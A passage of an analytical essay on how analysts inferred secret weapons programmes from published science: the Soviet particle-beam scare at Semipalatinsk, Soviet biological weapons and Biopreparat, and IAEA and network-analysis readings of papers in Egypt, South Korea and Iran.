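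Keegan's team read Soviet papers on high-energy physics and talked to scientists who had met their Soviet counterparts, because photographs of a building could not show whether Soviet physicists knew how to make such a machine work. They divided the weapon into components, and when an American physicist called one impossible, they looked for a Soviet who had already solved the problem. When critics said liquid hydrogen was too dangerous to use in the way the Air Force proposed, the team found Soviet papers on using it that way. They credited Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, and a colleague with working out how to generate power from explosions. They also learned that Soviet engineers could store electrical energy in pressurised water at 40 times the density anyone in the West had managed.

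In July 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov visited an American weapons laboratory and described how to use electron beams to produce nuclear fusion. American officials promptly classified much of what he had said.

By 1977 physicists working for the Air Force had reported Soviet success in all seven areas of physics that a beam weapon required. Some officials believed the Soviets could have a prototype in 1978 and a working weapon in 1980.

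This argument has two flaws. The smaller is that if the team was 90% sure of each of the seven findings, and they were independent, the chance that all seven were right was only 48%. The larger is that the findings were all about what Soviet physicists were able to do. Robinson's own sources described fifteen years of open exchange between American and Soviet physicists, mostly about nuclear power. Rudakov was working on fusion, and a Novosibirsk institute was exporting some of the equipment in question to the United States for commercial use. A Soviet Union that wanted only fusion power would have published much the same papers, so their likelihood ratio for a weapon was not far above one.

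Keegan predicted that the experiments would force the Soviets to release hydrogen gas, and that early-warning satellites would be able to detect it. Starting in November 1975, the satellites detected it on seven occasions. This successful prediction was only weak evidence of a weapon, because anyone using hydrogen on that scale, for any purpose, might have had to release or burn some of it.

### The physicists' objections

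The Air Force asked a panel of its scientific advisers to examine the evidence. The panel met for three days and rejected nearly all of it, including the ideas about generating power from nuclear explosions, storing that power and accelerating the particles. The panel said that even if the Soviets built the machine, nobody knew how to keep such a beam stable.

The CIA's nuclear advisers took longer and were more generous. According to an official who described their report to Robinson, they found no technical errors in the Air Force's analysis and agreed that hundreds of Soviet laboratories were developing technology that a beam weapon could use. But they would not accept the Air Force's account of Semipalatinsk, because they were troubled by the idea that the Soviets could have perfected seven critical technologies there so quickly without American intelligence noticing.

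The two agencies agreed on much of the physics but disagreed about the site's purpose. The CIA's advisers and other physicists suggested about twenty other uses for it, including testing supersonic ramjets, a type of jet engine, and testing nuclear reactors for commercial use. The Air Force concluded that it had ruled out each of these and regarded that as support for the beam weapon. Eliminating alternatives works only if the true explanation is on the list, and as far as Pike could discover, nobody had suggested it.

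After the *Aviation Week* story, President Carter and Defense Secretary Harold Brown denied that the Soviets had made a breakthrough. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected that a single worst-case analysis might turn out to be right, but "something that depends on a whole group of them never is." They were right to reject Keegan's explanation even though none of them could say what the site was for.

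### What visitors found in 1992

Western visitors toured Semipalatinsk in September 1992 and learned that the site was Baikal-1, a test centre for nuclear rockets. A nuclear rocket engine uses a reactor to heat hydrogen, which rushes out of the nozzle and pushes the rocket forward.

That explained nearly everything. The main building was so large because it had to service three test reactors at once. The underground spheres were tanks for the liquid hydrogen that the tank cars delivered. Their steel could be fairly thin because the builders had filled the gap between each tank and the surrounding rock with concrete. The tanks therefore didn't need what Keegan's side had worked to show the Soviets could do, which was weld steel thick enough to contain a nuclear explosion. The sensors measured radiation from the open-air tests, so the analysts who first took them for safety monitors were nearly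 right. The flames that the satellites detected were burning hydrogen from the rocket engines.

Two of the rejected suggestions, the ramjet and the reactor, were each about half right. Pike gives several reasons why nobody combined them. The United States had cancelled its own nuclear rocket before the Soviets began testing theirs, the Soviets had announced no such programme, and a nuclear rocket had no obvious mission. The Soviets also scheduled reactor tests for times when American photographic satellites were not overhead. But Pike mainly blames some intelligence officials' preference for worst-case explanations, and the support those explanations got from people whose budgets would benefit.

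American intelligence reported more than half a dozen tests around 1976, which does not fit the dates the Soviets later gave, and the discrepancy remains unresolved. At least one reactor had also been used in laser experiments, so the suspected connection with beam weapons had some basis. The tour did show that Keegan's main piece of evidence was not a beam weapon, and 1980 had passed without one appearing. But a tour of one site could not establish whether physicists elsewhere in the Soviet Union had worked on a particle beam for military use.

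Pike credits the uproar over the false alarm with giving the Carter administration the political impetus to expand American research on beam weapons, including a large project on space lasers that later became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. In the 1980s, young Russian scientists who had read the Western reports were reportedly thrilled to be posted to Semipalatinsk, because they assumed they would be working on "Keegan's beam". Their morale suffered when they found that it didn't exist.

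### What readers made of Soviet biology papers

Purpose is even harder to infer in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work for peaceful or protective purposes, such as vaccine research. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the original British draft. Whether a laboratory was breaking the treaty therefore often depended on what its work was for, and the treaty provided no on-site inspections to find out.

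The Defense Intelligence Agency called peaceful and military disease research "virtually indistinguishable" in 1986. William Beisel, a senior scientist at the US Army's biological research centre, had said much the same about genetic engineering two years earlier. *Averting biological warfare*, a June 1984 magazine article reprinted by ConvergenceRI, quotes him telling a reporter, "It all comes down to intent." Beisel's centre was doing defensive research on dangerous diseases, so a suspicious Soviet reader could have compiled an alarming list of American papers.

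William Kucewicz, an editorial writer for *The Wall Street Journal*, drew up such a list for the Soviet Union. The newspaper ran his eight-part series, "Beyond 'Yellow Rain'", in April and May 1984. One part, *Surveying the Lethal Literature*, argued from published research, and the Harvard biochemist Elkan Blout replied in a letter to the editor (Blout, 1984).

Kucewicz had found at least three dozen Soviet papers on venoms and other natural poisons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee, appeared repeatedly among the authors. Kucewicz admitted that any one of the papers would look like ordinary Western research, but he based his argument on their number and order. Richard Lukens, a biochemist who had reviewed the Soviet literature for a government consultant, told him that the topics had progressed over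 the years as they would in a weapons programme. Lukens concluded that the papers were a small visible part of such a programme.

For the series, Kucewicz used the literature to check what émigrés had told him about a secret programme. This method had a good precedent. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled geneticist, claimed in 1976 that a huge nuclear accident had happened in the Soviet Union in 1957. Western scientists doubted him until he found about a hundred Soviet studies that supported his claim. But his claim was much easier to check, because scientists can hardly study widespread radioactive contamination unless something has contaminated the land, while they have many reasons to study venom besides making weapons.

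Blout supported this objection by citing a 1983 review article that listed 180 references on the same kind of research, from more than 60 laboratories in 12 countries. His own laboratory did such work, and he said a Soviet editorial writer could have written the same article about him. Toxins interested biochemists because they are stable proteins with strong effects in tiny amounts, and they might lead to treatments for cancer and nerve diseases.

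Blout's count answers the claim about the number of papers well. It doesn't directly answer the claim about their order, but a laboratory that simply wanted to know how a toxin works would probably take up the questions in a similar order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of countries with a secret toxin programme would publish a body of work like this, and that 75% of countries with equally active biochemists but no programme would too. An analyst who initially put the chance of a secret programme at 20% would then raise it to only 23%.

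Blout, himself a foreign member of the Soviet Academy, then concluded that military use was not an objective of the published Soviet work. He argued that open publication was a clear sign that no secrecy was involved, and that he knew many of the scientists and shared their aims. This conclusion went further than the evidence allowed. A state that wanted a respectable front for a secret programme would also publish, and knowing the scientists was weak evidence because the state may have kept the secret from them too.

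Michael Heylin, the editor of *Chemical and Engineering News*, was ruder. He accused the series of "garbled science, innuendo, hearsay, half-truths, and irrelevancies".

### Zinder's advice to the Pentagon

The most careful criticism came a few weeks before the series and concerned a different document, a paper that inferred a weapons threat from Soviet biology. Major General William Odom, the head of US Army intelligence, had asked Norton Zinder (1984), a molecular biologist at Rockefeller University, to review it.

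Zinder thought the paper worthless because it established only that the Soviets did science. He called it a shopping list and said that much of its science was wrong or incomplete. Its author had treated routine laboratory methods as significant, which Zinder compared to reporting that his wife cooked with pots. In one case, the paper suggested that Soviet scientists had transferred the genes for a toxin, when they had transferred ordinary, unrelated genes.

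He also told Odom what to look for instead. Nobody had analysed how Soviet institutes got their supplies and instruments, whether they made or bought them, or how one institute compared with another. If every order had to go through the KGB, the delays might allow slow work on one or two projects but certainly not on everything in the paper. A significant change in how institutes bought supplies could be an important sign. He proposed a workshop to compare Soviet and Western biology, and he wanted intelligence agencies to consult a few molecular biologists regularly. The comparison would have given an idea of what Soviet biology would look like without a weapons programme, which both the Pentagon paper and Kucewicz's article lacked.

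Blout concluded that there was no programme. Zinder, however, wrote that the Soviets might have begun serious work on biological weapons, or might do so later, but that the paper he had read had no bearing on the question.

People inside the Pentagon disagreed too. One of its science experts told Kucewicz that the open literature could support either reading, because the research had so many commercial and medical uses. An Air Force specialist in biochemical warfare complained that the military would not face up to the threat.

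### Evidence from outside the journals

Other evidence had come from the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where people began dying of anthrax in April 1979. American officials said the disease had escaped from a military laboratory, while the Soviets blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, doubted the American account. He had already disputed another American accusation, that Soviet-backed forces were spraying a poisonous "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and thought the rain was bee excrement. Officials never substantiated that charge, and the National Security Archive suggests that the experience affected how Meselson judged Sverdlovsk. Scientists and intelligence analysts were also applying different standards of proof.

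The American account of Sverdlovsk was right, and Meselson later helped confirm it. But in 1984, even someone who accepted that anthrax had escaped from a military site could think the site was doing defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

A few Soviet scientists tried to warn the West themselves. In 1983 Leonid Rvachev, who ran an epidemiology laboratory in Moscow, wrote to Western colleagues about his fear of genetically engineered weapons, though the letters quoted at the time did not describe a Soviet programme. An official at the US Centers for Disease Control stopped answering him when his letters turned from influenza to genes. Kucewicz (1985), in *Word From Behind the Iron Curtain*, reported that several Soviet scientists had secretly warned a Western visitor about a weapons programme. Given how his first series had been received, more anonymous testimony was unlikely to change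 anyone's mind.

### What Pasechnik and Alibek revealed

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a biological research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a network of secret laboratories behind a supposedly commercial organisation called Biopreparat (Wright, 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992.

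The fullest account is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Carus (2014) explains in a review, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, that the book draws on interviews with people who had worked in the programme, mostly laboratory scientists and their managers. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons work at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. Biopreparat was one of the programme's four main parts, alongside facilities of the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg puts the total at 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus an island for open-air testing. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start mass production if war approached.

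Estimates of the workforce vary. The Federation of American Scientists estimates more than 40,000 people, 9,000 of them scientists, while *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a historical review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, gives 65,000. The smaller number may leave out some of the ministries.

Defectors also make mistakes. Alibek later said that the Soviets had prepared an intercontinental missile to carry biological weapons. According to University of Maryland (2013) slides on this history, the claim does not appear in the records of his debriefing, and American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. Leitenberg found no evidence for it either.

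Other evidence confirmed the main story. British and American leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, and both men denied everything. When Alibek delivered one official denial to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true." Western inspectors made their first visits in 1991, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had existed. Soviet leadership papers, which Leitenberg obtained in 2006, show that Gorbachev had known about it all along.

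The table scores the two inferences from published work, together with the estimate that American and British intelligence held before Pasechnik arrived.

| Inference | Field | Method | Purpose | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keegan, 1977: the Soviets are close to a particle-beam weapon | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Not settled | Wrong |
| Kucewicz, 1984: Soviet biologists are using genetic engineering to make weapons | Right | Partly right | Right | Wrong (too small) | Partly right |
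| American and British intelligence, before October 1989: the Soviets have a biological weapons programme | Right | No claim | Right | Wrong (too small) | No claim |

Keegan was right that Soviet physicists were doing advanced work on particle beams, but they were not doing it at the site he was watching. Kucewicz's series was right about genetic engineering, and it named an institute near Novosibirsk that was one of Biopreparat's main laboratories. But it identified only three specialised laboratories, and the venoms it described get little mention in later accounts. It also made the work sound more advanced than it was. According to Leitenberg, the weapons in Soviet stockpiles in 1990 still used strains that had not been genetically modified.

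Most of that credit probably belongs to the émigrés, who had some knowledge of the subject and told Kucewicz a true story. He then found papers that were consistent with it, but they would also have been consistent with a false story.

### Why the papers could not reveal the purpose

Biopreparat made its purpose hard to see even from inside. The University of Maryland slides describe layers of cover stories at each institute. The first, for the local population, was that the institute did civilian research, which did make up about 15% of its work. The second, for people who needed to know more, was that it was developing defences against biological attack. Only staff with a special clearance officially knew that it was making weapons. At Vector, the institute near Novosibirsk, 30 people out of 4,200 had that clearance.

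Some of the others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, said that only someone very young could fail to understand what the work was for. Even so, a Vector scientist could have written an honest and accurate paper about a virus, believing that the research would help to make a vaccine. Close reading would not have uncovered a purpose that the author did not know.

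Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, identifies Ovchinnikov as the scientist who did most to persuade the leadership to start the new programme. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and he seems to have decided that only the army was rich enough to rescue it. He supposedly said that nobody would pay if you offered the Central Committee ten drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. Former weapons scientists said that he had no personal interest in the military research and used it to gain influence and money for the scientists he favoured.

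So Kucewicz had picked out the right man, but it is still unclear whether he had picked out the right papers. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute has said that it was among those chosen to carry out the secret decrees, which he says concerned "biosecurity". But the government also issued a decree in 1974 to develop biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. Ovchinnikov may have studied venoms for the army, or with the army's money because they interested him, or as part of the civilian programme. The papers would have looked the same in each case. Blout could have been right about the venom research and still badly wrong about what his Soviet colleagues were doing.

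"Purpose" can also mean, more narrowly, how the army would have used the weapons, which remains largely unknown. The former Biopreparat scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed lacked the clearance to see war plans, and Russia has kept its three main military laboratories closed to outsiders. Carus notes that information about the weapons themselves is one of the biggest gaps in their 900-page history of the programme.

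### What each side already believed

Since the papers fitted both readings, people tended to interpret them according to what they already believed. Keegan's supporters accused their opponents of this. Several members of the Air Force panel had worked on Seesaw, and one physicist accused them of assuming that Russians could not build what Americans had failed to build. American chemists had made that mistake about nerve agents in 1942. This time, however, the sceptics had also learned from experience why such beams are difficult to build, and their doubts were correct.

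Keegan's team was also biased. It believed that the Soviets were years ahead and determined to have the weapon, so it responded to every technical objection by looking for a Soviet who had overcome it, and it nearly always found one. Robinson reports that Keegan admitted he might be wrong about the weapon but insisted he was right about the Soviet will to build one.

The Soviets made the same kind of error about the United States, which had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that the Americans were turning over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. In 1970 an American army journal had published a speculative article about weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably took it more seriously than it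 deserved, because such an article in a Soviet journal would almost always have had official approval. Two retired Soviet generals later cited Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970 as evidence that the Americans had long been working on "genetic weapons".

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons. After 1969 a double agent passed on the claim that the American programme was continuing in secret. Officials stopped the operation in 1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision to break the Biological Weapons Convention.

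How many people in Moscow believed the American programme existed, and how many just found the claim useful, is unclear. Soviet military intelligence regularly exaggerated American capabilities, which helped secure money for weapons, and Zilinskas assumes its chiefs knew the truth. The KGB occasionally briefed scientists in the secret laboratories on the American threat but, according to the University of Maryland slides, never showed them any evidence. Soviet intelligence never found where the Americans were supposedly doing the work. The official explanation was that they had moved it into universities and private companies, which meant almost any American laboratory publishing on genetics could be part of it.

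## Counting papers and co-authors to find nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear inspectors can check scientific papers against a country's own declarations. William Kucewicz could not do this with Soviet biology papers, because Moscow had never given anyone a list of its biological research. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and they must declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies the promise. If a scientist publishes an experiment that the government should have declared and didn't, the agency can ask about it without first working out what the experiment was for, which is the dual-use problem that readers of Soviet biology could not solve.

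More ambitiously, some academics have tried to use networks of co-authors and citations to estimate how capable a country is of building a bomb.

### How the IAEA compares papers with declarations

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme alongside its declared facilities. Until then, the International Atomic Energy Agency had mostly audited what governments told it. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state declares more and gives inspectors wider access. The extra declarations cover nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, and future plans. Three members of the agency's staff, Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, wrote in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration* (2009) that checking some of these declarations depends largely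 on open sources.

They describe software filtering thousands of items and analysts reading hundreds of them every day. Useful items go into a database arranged by the stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and deal with the spent fuel. The agency pays for scientific databases because common search engines reach only a small fraction of what exists, and it employs people who read other languages. Analysts then compile a file on each state, covering its politics, laws and economy as well as its science. In 2009 they were producing more than 100 of these files a year.

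Evaluators compare the file with the state's declarations, inspectors' reports, satellite images and environmental samples. These samples are swabs that pick up microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Evaluators look for activities the state has left out, and for declared programmes that don't make sense as a whole. When they find a mismatch, the agency asks the government to explain it. The agency may also ask to visit the site and take samples, and the director general can report a violation to its board of governors.

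Published research is a fairly small part of this system. The IAEA (2014) said the core of its work would remain accounting for nuclear material and verifying those accounts in the field. Information from third parties, such as national intelligence services, is also a very small part of what the agency holds, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*. That describes only its volume, though, and a single tip can matter more than many papers.

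The agency can tolerate some false alarms because its first response is only to ask a question. If its analysts wrongly flagged 5% of innocent states, 100 files a year would lead to about five unnecessary enquiries. The agency also has to decide whether a state has *no* undeclared activities, which is a bigger difficulty. Barletta and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean there is nothing to find. A publication record with no suspicious signs is reassuring only to the extent that a secret project would have changed it.

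### What publications revealed in Egypt and South Korea

Egypt is the clearest case in which publications led to a discovery. The International Atomic Energy Agency began investigating after its staff found signs of undeclared nuclear activities in documents published by current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA*. The agency raised the matter with Egypt in September 2004 and sent inspectors.

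Egypt had not declared 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound, an unfinished pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, or 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003 in which it irradiated small amounts of uranium. Other undeclared work was up to 40 years old. The agency found no sign of a weapons programme, and Egypt blamed the omissions on differing interpretations of its obligations.

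Publications started the investigation, but the agency had already asked Egypt in 2001 about traces of nuclear material in swabs from shielded laboratory rooms. Egypt replied two years later that the particles came from contaminated reactor water. It is unclear what happened after the investigation. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's inspectorate, complained that its later annual reports hardly discussed Egypt and so gave the false impression that the matter was closed.

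The officials who published this work probably didn't think they were revealing a secret. The method is good at catching a government that has been careless about its declarations, but one determined to hide a weapons programme would presumably stop its scientists from publishing the incriminating parts.

South Korea had carried out three kinds of undeclared experiment, and each came to light in a different way. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) gives enough detail to tell them apart.

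Environmental samples revealed the plutonium work. In November 1997 inspectors found two suspicious particles in swabs from a research reactor site in Seoul. The technique was fairly new and the agency treated the result cautiously. South Korea acknowledged nothing when asked in 1999. More samples confirmed the finding in 2003, and in March 2004 the government admitted that scientists had tried to separate a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982.

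South Korean scientists tried to enrich uranium by a chemical method between 1979 and 1981 and achieved almost nothing. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. After the International Atomic Energy Agency sent an enquiry based on open-source information, South Korea declared the experiment in October 2004, more than twenty years after it ended. It is unclear from the agency's report whether that information was a scientific paper.

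The most serious work was laser enrichment of uranium at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. The agency asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but did not allow them to take samples, and it continued to say that the laser programme used no nuclear material. In August 2004, in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea admitted that scientists had enriched uranium there in 2000. They had made 0.2 grams, far too little for a weapon.

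### What an outsider made of the South Korean laser papers

Gorwitz, an independent researcher, had been reading South Korea's laser papers for years. In *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* (1996), he correctly identified the institute, its technique and the help it was getting from American and Russian scientists. He believed the purpose was to separate isotopes of the lanthanides, a family of metals with uses in civilian reactors.

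According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the equipment's original purpose was indeed to separate forms of gadolinium, one of the lanthanides. But the IAEA later judged that the institute's scientists had already run a test with uranium in 1993 and 1994, two years before the survey. Enrichment was still four years away in 1996, so Gorwitz could not have found it then, but he could have found signs that the scientists were interested in uranium.

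Gorwitz did find them after the government's admission. In his updated survey, *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience* (2004), he pointed out that open papers on uranium vapour went back to the early 1990s. He had called the South Korean literature "limited in nature" in 1996, and now he called it "fairly detailed". Eight more years of papers explain some of the change, but hindsight probably explains some too. Even then, he thought most of the research had clearly been for industry and medicine.

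The South Korean government may not have known about the experiments either. It told the agency that only the institute's president had authorised them and that about 14 scientists had taken part. If the government did not know, a study of South Korea's foreign policy, budgets or strategic motives would not have revealed the experiments.

| Inference | Field | Method | Purpose | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
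| IAEA, 2004: Egypt has undeclared nuclear activities | Right | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| IAEA, 2004: South Korea has an undeclared activity (the chemical enrichment experiment) | Right | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Gorwitz, 1996: South Korea is developing laser separation for lanthanides | Right | Right | Partly right | No claim | No claim |

The agency's inferences, like Flyorov's, score well partly because they claim little. The agency needed only enough evidence to justify a question, and inspectors could find out the rest.

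### Measuring a country's capability from its scientific networks

Academics who study these networks have no inspectors, so they must infer much more from the papers. In *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (2012), Kas, Khadka and colleagues set out to describe the capabilities of countries involved in producing nuclear weapons, their relative positions and the connections between them. They were interested in regional powers and peripheral countries as well as the long-standing nuclear states. Their approach assumes that the public network of scientists resembles the network a country would use to make a weapon.

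An analyst first collects papers on nuclear subjects and assigns each author to an institution and a country. In a *co-authorship network*, a line joins two researchers who have written a paper together. In a *citation network*, an arrow runs from a paper to the earlier work it cites. Co-authorship suggests that researchers worked together and may have shared practical know-how, while a citation shows only that the citing researcher knew of a result. The analyst can also sort the papers by subject to see which parts of the fuel cycle a country's scientists have studied.

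The simplest measure of a researcher's position is *degree*, the number of co-authors. Another common one is *betweenness*, which picks out people who connect groups that would otherwise be separate:

$$C_B(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest chains of co-authors linking researchers $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those chains that pass through researcher $v$. The sum counts each pair of other researchers once.

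Suppose three scientists at a university have all written papers with one another, and so have three at a military institute. A visiting foreigner has written one paper with a member of the university group and another with a member of the institute group. The visitor has only two co-authors, while those two members have three each. But every chain of co-authors between the groups runs through the visitor, who therefore has a betweenness of 9, one for each pairing of a university scientist with an institute scientist. The visitor's two co-authors score 8 each, and everyone else scores 0.

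An analyst looking for signs of foreign help with a weapon would want to know about this visitor, but a popular professor on sabbatical would get the same score. The calculation identifies people who could pass on knowledge. The analyst still has to find out whether they did and what the knowledge was for.

Secrecy causes a worse problem, because if a country takes its best weapons scientists out of the journals, as the Americans did in 1940, its measured capability falls while its real capability is rising. An analyst could treat the fall as a silence signal, but then both more papers and fewer papers would count as evidence of a weapons programme. To avoid this, the analyst has to decide beforehand which pattern to expect at each stage of a programme.

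A real test would use only papers published before a cutoff date, include countries with and without weapons programmes, and check whether the measures could distinguish the two groups. Several later studies tested something easier or used other data.

*Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023) used machine learning to forecast how expertise would develop. Its nuclear data consisted of papers with at least one of 51 expert-chosen keywords in the title or abstract. The keywords included "plutonium" and "enriched uranium", but also "radiation safety", "civil engineer" and "international community", so the data would have included a lot of harmless work. Most of the links in the data were repeats, with the same groups of scientists continuing to work on the same subjects. A model can do well on such data by predicting more repeats, but an analyst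 looking for a secret project mainly wants to know when scientists have changed direction. More importantly, the model was predicting the public research record, so even perfect forecasts would not have shown that it could find a hidden programme.

*Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (2023) looked at how influence spreads through nuclear research over time. Nuclear scientists are usually influential because they are good at their work, so influence alone is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

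Other researchers started from countries already known to have secret programmes. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' seminar and workshop *Network Analysis and the Structure of Scientific Communities in Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2016) covered Iran and Pakistan. *Technology, Materials, and Knowledge Transfer in Nuclear Proliferation Networks* adds North Korea and supply networks. Such work can show how scientists in weapons programmes organise themselves, but without a comparison group it can't show whether those in peaceful programmes do so differently.

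*The nuclear network* (Goldblum, 2019) compared a network with the historical record of which states had sought nuclear weapons. The network linked whole states through several layers of relationships, including conflict, trade and nuclear cooperation. States with more latent conflict and more nuclear cooperation were more likely to have pursued weapons, and states that depended more on trade were less likely. This was the most relevant test of the group, but it used no scientific papers, and finding a correlation across past cases is easier than finding an unknown programme.

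Morstein and Perry (2000), in *Commercial Nuclear Trading Networks as Indicators of Nuclear Weapons Intentions*, had also looked beyond papers, to the nuclear trade. In 1984, Norton Zinder had similarly advised the Pentagon to study how Soviet biology institutes got their supplies. A laboratory's purchases can reveal more about its purpose than its publications do, because buyers seldom pay for specialised equipment they don't intend to use.

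### Iran's growing literature and its foreign specialist

The world learned about Iran's secret nuclear facilities from an exiled opposition group rather than from scientific papers. In August 2002 the group publicly described an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, which Western intelligence agencies had reportedly been watching already. Inspectors visited early the next year and later found particles of undeclared enriched uranium in their samples. Iran had bought enrichment technology from the black-market network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear official, whose other known customers were Libya and North Korea.

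*Scientometric Analysis of Nuclear Science and Technology Research Output in Iran* found that the country's nuclear literature grew exponentially from 1990 to 2010. Universities and other academic institutions produced most of it, and about 93% of the papers had more than one author.

That curve doesn't match the history of Iran's nuclear weapons work. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, that only some activities continued afterwards, and that there were no credible signs of any after 2009. The number of papers kept growing after the coordinated effort stopped. Iranian research in nearly every science was expanding quickly in those years, so nuclear papers would probably have multiplied with or without a weapons project.

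Gorwitz also compiled bibliographies of this literature. Aftergood (2008), in *Iranian Nuclear Science Research*, thought the February 2008 edition showed the scale of the research. By July the list also covered shock waves and carbon fibres, and Gorwitz said the Iranian programme "appears to be entering a more mature stage", according to FAS's *Iranian Nuclear Science*. That was a reasonable description of Iran's nuclear research as a whole, but it didn't show whether Iran was working on a weapon, because both subjects have many civilian uses and the coordinated weapons effort had ended more than four years earlier.

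Publications were more useful when investigators already had a name. In November 2011 the agency reported strong indications that a foreign explosives specialist had helped Iran with weapons-related work. A member state had told it about his earlier career in another country's weapons programme. The agency then read his publications and verified that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially to help make tiny industrial diamonds. He told a Russian newspaper that he was not a nuclear physicist. His papers helped to establish what he knew, but they were also consistent with the innocent explanation.

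More recent evidence suggests how much a reader of public sources might miss. Israel targeted Iranian nuclear scientists during the twelve-day war of June 2025. In *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12 Day War*, the Institute for Science and International Security looked for links between these scientists and Iran's past and present weapons organisations. It could not establish a link for eight of them because too little was public about their careers or expertise. A keyword search for nuclear papers might have missed two of the eight, an antenna specialist and a prominent AI expert. Some of the eight may have had no link, since being targeted by Israel doesn't prove that someone worked on weapons.

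The table shows what first exposed each activity and what published sources contributed.

| Undeclared or secret work | First known sign | What published sources added |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt: uranium and plutonium-related experiments | Particles in samples, which Egypt explained away | Started the investigation in 2004 |
| South Korea: chemical enrichment, 1979–1981 | Open sources | Prompted the enquiry |
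| South Korea: plutonium separation, 1982 | Particles in samples | No recorded role |
| South Korea: laser enrichment, 2000 | The government's own declaration, after it had refused visits | Had revealed the lasers but not the enrichment |
| Iran: enrichment plant at Natanz | Informants and intelligence | No recorded role |
| Iran: weapons research | Intelligence and leaked documents | Helped to check a foreign specialist's background |

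### Were these countries already under suspicion?

One objection to all these cases is that analysts knew where to look. Egypt had pursued a nuclear weapons option in the 1960s, and South Korea had started a weapons programme in the 1970s before American pressure ended it. In late 2004, Arms Control Today's *IAEA Investigating Egypt and Taiwan* noted that Egypt and Taiwan were both known to have had weapons programmes, though neither showed any sign of a current one. Gorwitz chose South Korea and Iran because he was already interested in them.

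The objection is hard to answer for the network studies that began with known programmes. It is weaker against the IAEA, which reviews over 100 states a year whether or not they are under suspicion. Few people in 2004 thought that Egypt or South Korea was building a bomb, but the agency's routine reading still raised questions that led to the discovery of violations.

The agency doesn't publish how many of its literature-based enquiries had innocent answers, so outsiders can't calculate how often its suspicions were correct. The violations it found this way were also small, and many were old. They show that reading publications can uncover undeclared experiments, but not whether it can uncover an active weapons programme, because neither country had one.

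Analysts also have to allow for false or planted papers. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, written for an IAEA symposium, warns that they could compromise the analysis of open sources, including scientific literature. The agency has some protection because it can send inspectors, but false papers could distort a capability score calculated from thousands of papers unless someone checks them.

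Syria is a harder test of this method, and published papers seem not to have revealed its suspected reactor. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert, and in 2011 the agency concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The public case rested on satellite images, photographs from inside the building and particles inspectors collected there. American officials said that North Korea had helped to build it. A country that imports a design and the people who understand it needs far fewer scientists of its own, and those scientists may have nothing new to publish.

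## Patents and China's secret chip-making machine

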